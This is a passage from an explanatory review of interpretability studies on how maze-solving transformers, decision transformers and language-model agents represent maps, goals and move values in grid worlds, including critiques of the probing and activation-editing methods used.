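The rotary network had one feature for each passage, while the other network had two, one specific to the passage and one that appeared at semicolons in general. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, since editing along a probe's single direction would also have changed the general feature.

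The researchers added a passage by raising its feature to a high value at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. Adding usually worked better. In the network with learned text positions, adding worked in 35 percent of cases and removing never did, but the removals failed because the test mazes had one more passage than the network had seen in training, and it could not handle the longer prompts. Only the rotary network can therefore be used to compare adding with removing.

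Adding a passage resembles writing a false cheese into channel 55 of the convolutional network, which also worked. Removal may be harder in the transformer because the names of the two squares remain in the prompt, where later layers can still access them. In the convolutional network, by contrast, Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector from every channel of a layer on which all later layers depend.

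Neither maze study edited the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an attention head that consistently attends to the marker that closes the target's description, and they suspect that a later head uses it to retrieve the target's name. Replacing that name in the activations would test how these networks represent their goal.

### Random walks and shortest paths

Naming squares by their coordinates makes a map easy to learn. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, gave the squares of 4 × 4 grids random two-letter names that changed from grid to grid, and wrote compass moves between them. The network, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had to combine the moves to learn where a square was.

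One network learned to continue random walks. By layer 8, linear probes recovered the squares' coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The researchers then erased the activations of all earlier compass moves at the input to a chosen layer and tested whether the network could complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. It almost always failed when they erased them in early layers and always succeeded at layer 8 or later. By that point, the network had moved the information it needed to other tokens.

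Other networks read a walk through the grid and then had to give the shortest path between two squares. They depended on the compass moves in every layer and had no clear map. One of them represented squares on opposite sides of the grid's middle line almost identically. Further training with random walks in the prompt improved its performance on new grids, but it still depended on the moves.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration leads to maps and goal-directed training leads to narrower methods. But the two groups of networks also differed in what they had to predict. The shortest-path networks received no training signal for the walk, so training put less pressure on them to compute where each step led. Either way, a transformer that finds short paths need not contain a map. This fits Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's finding that the task and the available actions both affect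 how a network represents space.

### Transformers with an agent-centered view

A decision transformer learns from recorded games to predict the next action, given what the agent observes and how much reward it should still collect. Bloom and Colognese (2023) studied one in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. Its observation is already agent-centered, because it receives a 7 × 7 patch of squares from the agent's point of view. The agent can turn left, turn right or go forward. It has to reach a goal square and loses a point if it hits a wall or a moving obstacle.

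The network has one layer, and the researchers removed some of its nonlinear steps, so they could calculate how much each input number directly favors "forward" over "right". The observation describes each square by an object code and a color code. For the square directly ahead, the contribution is

0.27 · object − 0.742 · color.

| Square ahead | Object code | Color code | Contribution to "forward" over "right" |
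|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

These two weights already make the agent avoid walls and favor entering the goal. This works without the goal's position on the map, because the same input entry always describes the square ahead. The numbers also depend on an arbitrary encoding that gives an obstacle three quarters of the goal's value. Bloom, who did most of the analysis, thinks this encoding is why early versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as the obstacles.

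The requested reward can reverse the agent's behavior. When it was −1, the agent did not enter the goal. Without one of its two attention heads, the agent entered it from above, and without its fully connected layers, the agent entered it from the left. The observation is agent-centered, but the walls in view probably reveal which side of the room the agent is on. Without the other head, the agent hit obstacles even when the requested reward was high. Bloom and Colognese present these results as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

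A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023), studied a task that requires memory. The agent starts next to a key or a ball and must later turn toward the matching object at the end of a corridor. The network learns a separate vector for each object at each place in the view, so the architecture does not encode that a ball beside the agent and a ball farther ahead are the same kind of object.

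After training, a single direction in the network's activations separated keys from balls at several of the positions where the agent might see the first object. Changing the activations along this direction often reversed the agent's choice between left and right. Bloom and Bailey also misled the network by adding two objects of the wrong kind to its first view. The added objects usually had 80 to 90 percent of the effect of swapping the real object.

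The network thus kept the object's identity and discarded its offset. That identity determines where the agent will go, but a probe for a goal position in either agent-centered or map coordinates would not detect it.

### A language model's map of the grid

Large language models learn from ordinary text, so a prompt can describe the same grid to them in many ways. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested Llama 3 models on 5 × 5 grids and found that explicit coordinates worked best. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66 percent of trials with coordinates in a structured format, but in at most 30 percent with drawn grids or prose. Linear readouts of the agent's and goal's squares mostly failed when Martorell trained them on one format and tested them on another, although some individual units tracked the agent's absolute position across formats.

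Agent-centered text seems harder for language models. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the largest Qwen model it tested, both older models, struggled to keep track of spatial relations as an agent moved and turned.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt showed the whole grid as symbols, with numbered rows and columns, and the model reasoned in text before choosing up, down, left or right. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open rooms to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent in the smallest grids to 78.7 percent in the largest.

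To decode a map, the researchers gave a probe the activations from the last three tokens of the prompt and the coordinates of one square. The probe predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A probe with a hidden layer found the goal's square in 83 to 99 percent of cases and the agent's in 72 to 100 percent, depending on the size of the grid. But it also labeled several neighboring squares "goal" or "agent", so its precision was low, and it missed many walls. When the researchers kept only the most probable square for the goal and for the agent, each was on average less than two steps from the true square.

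On 11 × 11 grids, this probe classified 75.7 percent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. However, the comparison cannot show this. A linear probe that receives the activations h and the coordinates x and y computes a score for each label k,

s_k(x, y) = u_k · h + v_k x + w_k y + b_k.

The activations change the score for "goal" by the same amount at every square, so they don't affect which square scores highest for "goal" relative to open floor. This probe would fail even if the model stored the goal's column and row in linear form. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did.

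### Rotated grids, reasoning and offsets

The researchers also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. This is some evidence against a directional habit, but the average could hide one. If the original grids already had goals in every direction, a model that preferred to go right would do better in some rotated grids and worse in others, and the differences would cancel out. The size of the change in individual grids would be more informative. Rotation also doesn't distinguish between the two codes, because a model could pass the test with either.

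After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from 75 to 60 percent. Accuracy in decoding the model's first move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Sequences of five or more moves were decoded more accurately from activations before the reasoning, although accuracy for five moves was only 7.3 percent. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid toward its next action.

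The apparent loss of the map could also be a switch to agent-centered coordinates. If the model worked out that the goal was "four right, two up" and kept only that, a probe for numbered squares would show a loss even though the model still had the information it needed. The appendix includes probes for the length of the shortest path to the goal, which were off by about three steps before and after reasoning, but none for the goal's offset or direction. The researchers therefore did not test for an agent-centered code as they did for a map. They could do so by training the same kind of probe to predict the goal's offset from the agent instead of a square's coordinates, and testing it with the agent in new positions.

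They also found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves in the real grid were optimal on its decoded map. This figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal in open areas, so many mistakes would be optimal even on an unrelated map. Overall, the decoded map predicted the model's moves no better than the real grid did.

In a causal test on 7 × 7 grids, the researchers moved the agent or the goal and inserted activations from the changed prompt into a run on the original one. Editing one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Editing all layers together did change it, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. This test is much less precise, because replacing the activations at the grid tokens in every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing all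 the activations just before the answer can copy the other answer. In the convolutional maze network, by contrast, changing a single activation could redirect the mouse.

### Values that agents represent but do not act on

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported evidence that a model can represent the goal's position and even the best way to reach it, yet still choose another move. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 5 × 5 grids that were initially mostly hidden. At each step, the agent observes the four neighboring squares, and the prompt lists its coordinates, the goal's coordinates and every square it has observed. The models reached the goal within 24 steps in 12.6 to 58.1 percent of episodes and often went back and forth between the same squares.

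Poor knowledge of the grid doesn't explain these failures. A separate linear readout for each square classified it as free, blocked or still unknown. For GPT-OSS-20B, the readouts were right for 96.3 percent of squares and reproduced the whole map in 72.2 percent of cases. This supports the suspicion that the linear probe on larger grids failed because of its design, although a 5 × 5 grid with a written list of known squares is an easier case.

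Luo and colleagues then defined the value of a move a as

V(a) = −d(s_a, g),

where s_a is the square the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path that avoids known obstacles. Unknown squares count as free. In one of their examples, the agent is at column 1, row 1, the goal is at column 1, row 4, and the square directly above the agent is blocked. Going left or right leaves four steps, so both moves have a value of −4. Going down leaves six, because the agent then has to walk around the obstacle. A rule that ignores obstacles would count only four steps there and rate all three moves equally.

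The researchers trained a linear readout on the last token of the prompt to predict the four values, then compared the move it rated highest with the model's choice. The table shows the share of situations in which each was correct.

| Model | Both right | Readout right, move wrong | Readout wrong, move right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
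| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The four values are agent-centered because each belongs to a step from the agent's current square. An appendix shows that linear readouts could also recover the distance to the goal from every square of the grid, including squares where an obstacle forces a detour. These distances form a map-level code much like the value map in a Value Iteration Network. Getting the four values from this map requires a lookup at the agent's position, which a linear readout cannot do by itself, so the models seem to have computed information in both forms.

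The values are "represented" only in the sense that a readout trained on the correct answers can recover them. Luo and colleagues compared their value readout with a simple distance rule, but not with a readout from an untrained network. The prompt also asks for the coordinates of the next square instead of a direction, so a model that assigned the highest value to "up" but wrote the wrong coordinates would appear not to have used its values. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons briefly after the point where the researchers read the values, so its errors may arise during that reasoning.

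Their causal tests compare two kinds of edit. Pushing the activations along the readout's own direction, by the amount the readout implied, barely changed the models' preferences. For the other edit, called Natural Value Transport, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one square is blocked. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the change in activations Δh from the change in decoded values Δv, by minimizing

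Σ_i ‖Δh_i − BΔv_i‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where λ limits the size of B. Multiplying B by a desired change in values then gives an edit. In later layers, these edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently than random edits of the same size did.

The researchers combined the two methods by using the readout to select a move at each step and the edit to make the model more likely to choose it. On 100 test maps, the success rate rose from 14 to 30 percent for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for the larger Qwen model. If a move would have hit a known obstacle or left the grid, their program also replaced it with the readout's best valid move, which may have contributed to the gains.

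The successful edits may act on the model's information about the map rather than on values. Blocking a square changes both, and B can pick up both changes. An edit that favors "right" over "up" might work by making the model treat the way up as blocked.

### What a decoded goal is worth

The disagreements in the table matter most to someone trying to find an agent's goal, because they show that an accurately decoded goal can still be a poor guide to what the agent will do. The readouts were right in at least 97.9 percent of situations, whether or not the model moved well. Using them to predict the agent's next move would have given the wrong answer in at least 34 percent of situations for the larger Qwen model and 60 percent for the smaller one.

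The goal in these experiments came from the prompt, so decoding it may show only that the model has processed its instructions. Arghal and colleagues found that other things also influenced the model's behavior. When they placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of episodes, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Heist agents also collected keys they didn't need. To show that a decoded goal drives an agent's behavior, researchers would have to use it to predict the agent's mistakes as well as its successes, and show that changing it changes where the agent goes.

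The search is also harder than in a convolutional policy. In the maze network, an investigator can move the cheese and look for activations that move with it. In a maze transformer, the same passage can appear anywhere in the randomly ordered list. Averaging activations by text position would blur the signal for that passage, so the investigator has to align the runs by content, for example at the semicolon after each passage.

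With a language model, investigators must also choose when to examine its activations. The map was clearest in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, and the next move was clearer after the reasoning. By then, the model may also have written down the goal's position or its planned direction, and that text can influence later tokens. Editing the original grid at that point would leave the text unchanged. An investigator could instead edit the goal before the reasoning begins, let the model write its reasoning again, and check whether both the text and the moves follow the new goal.
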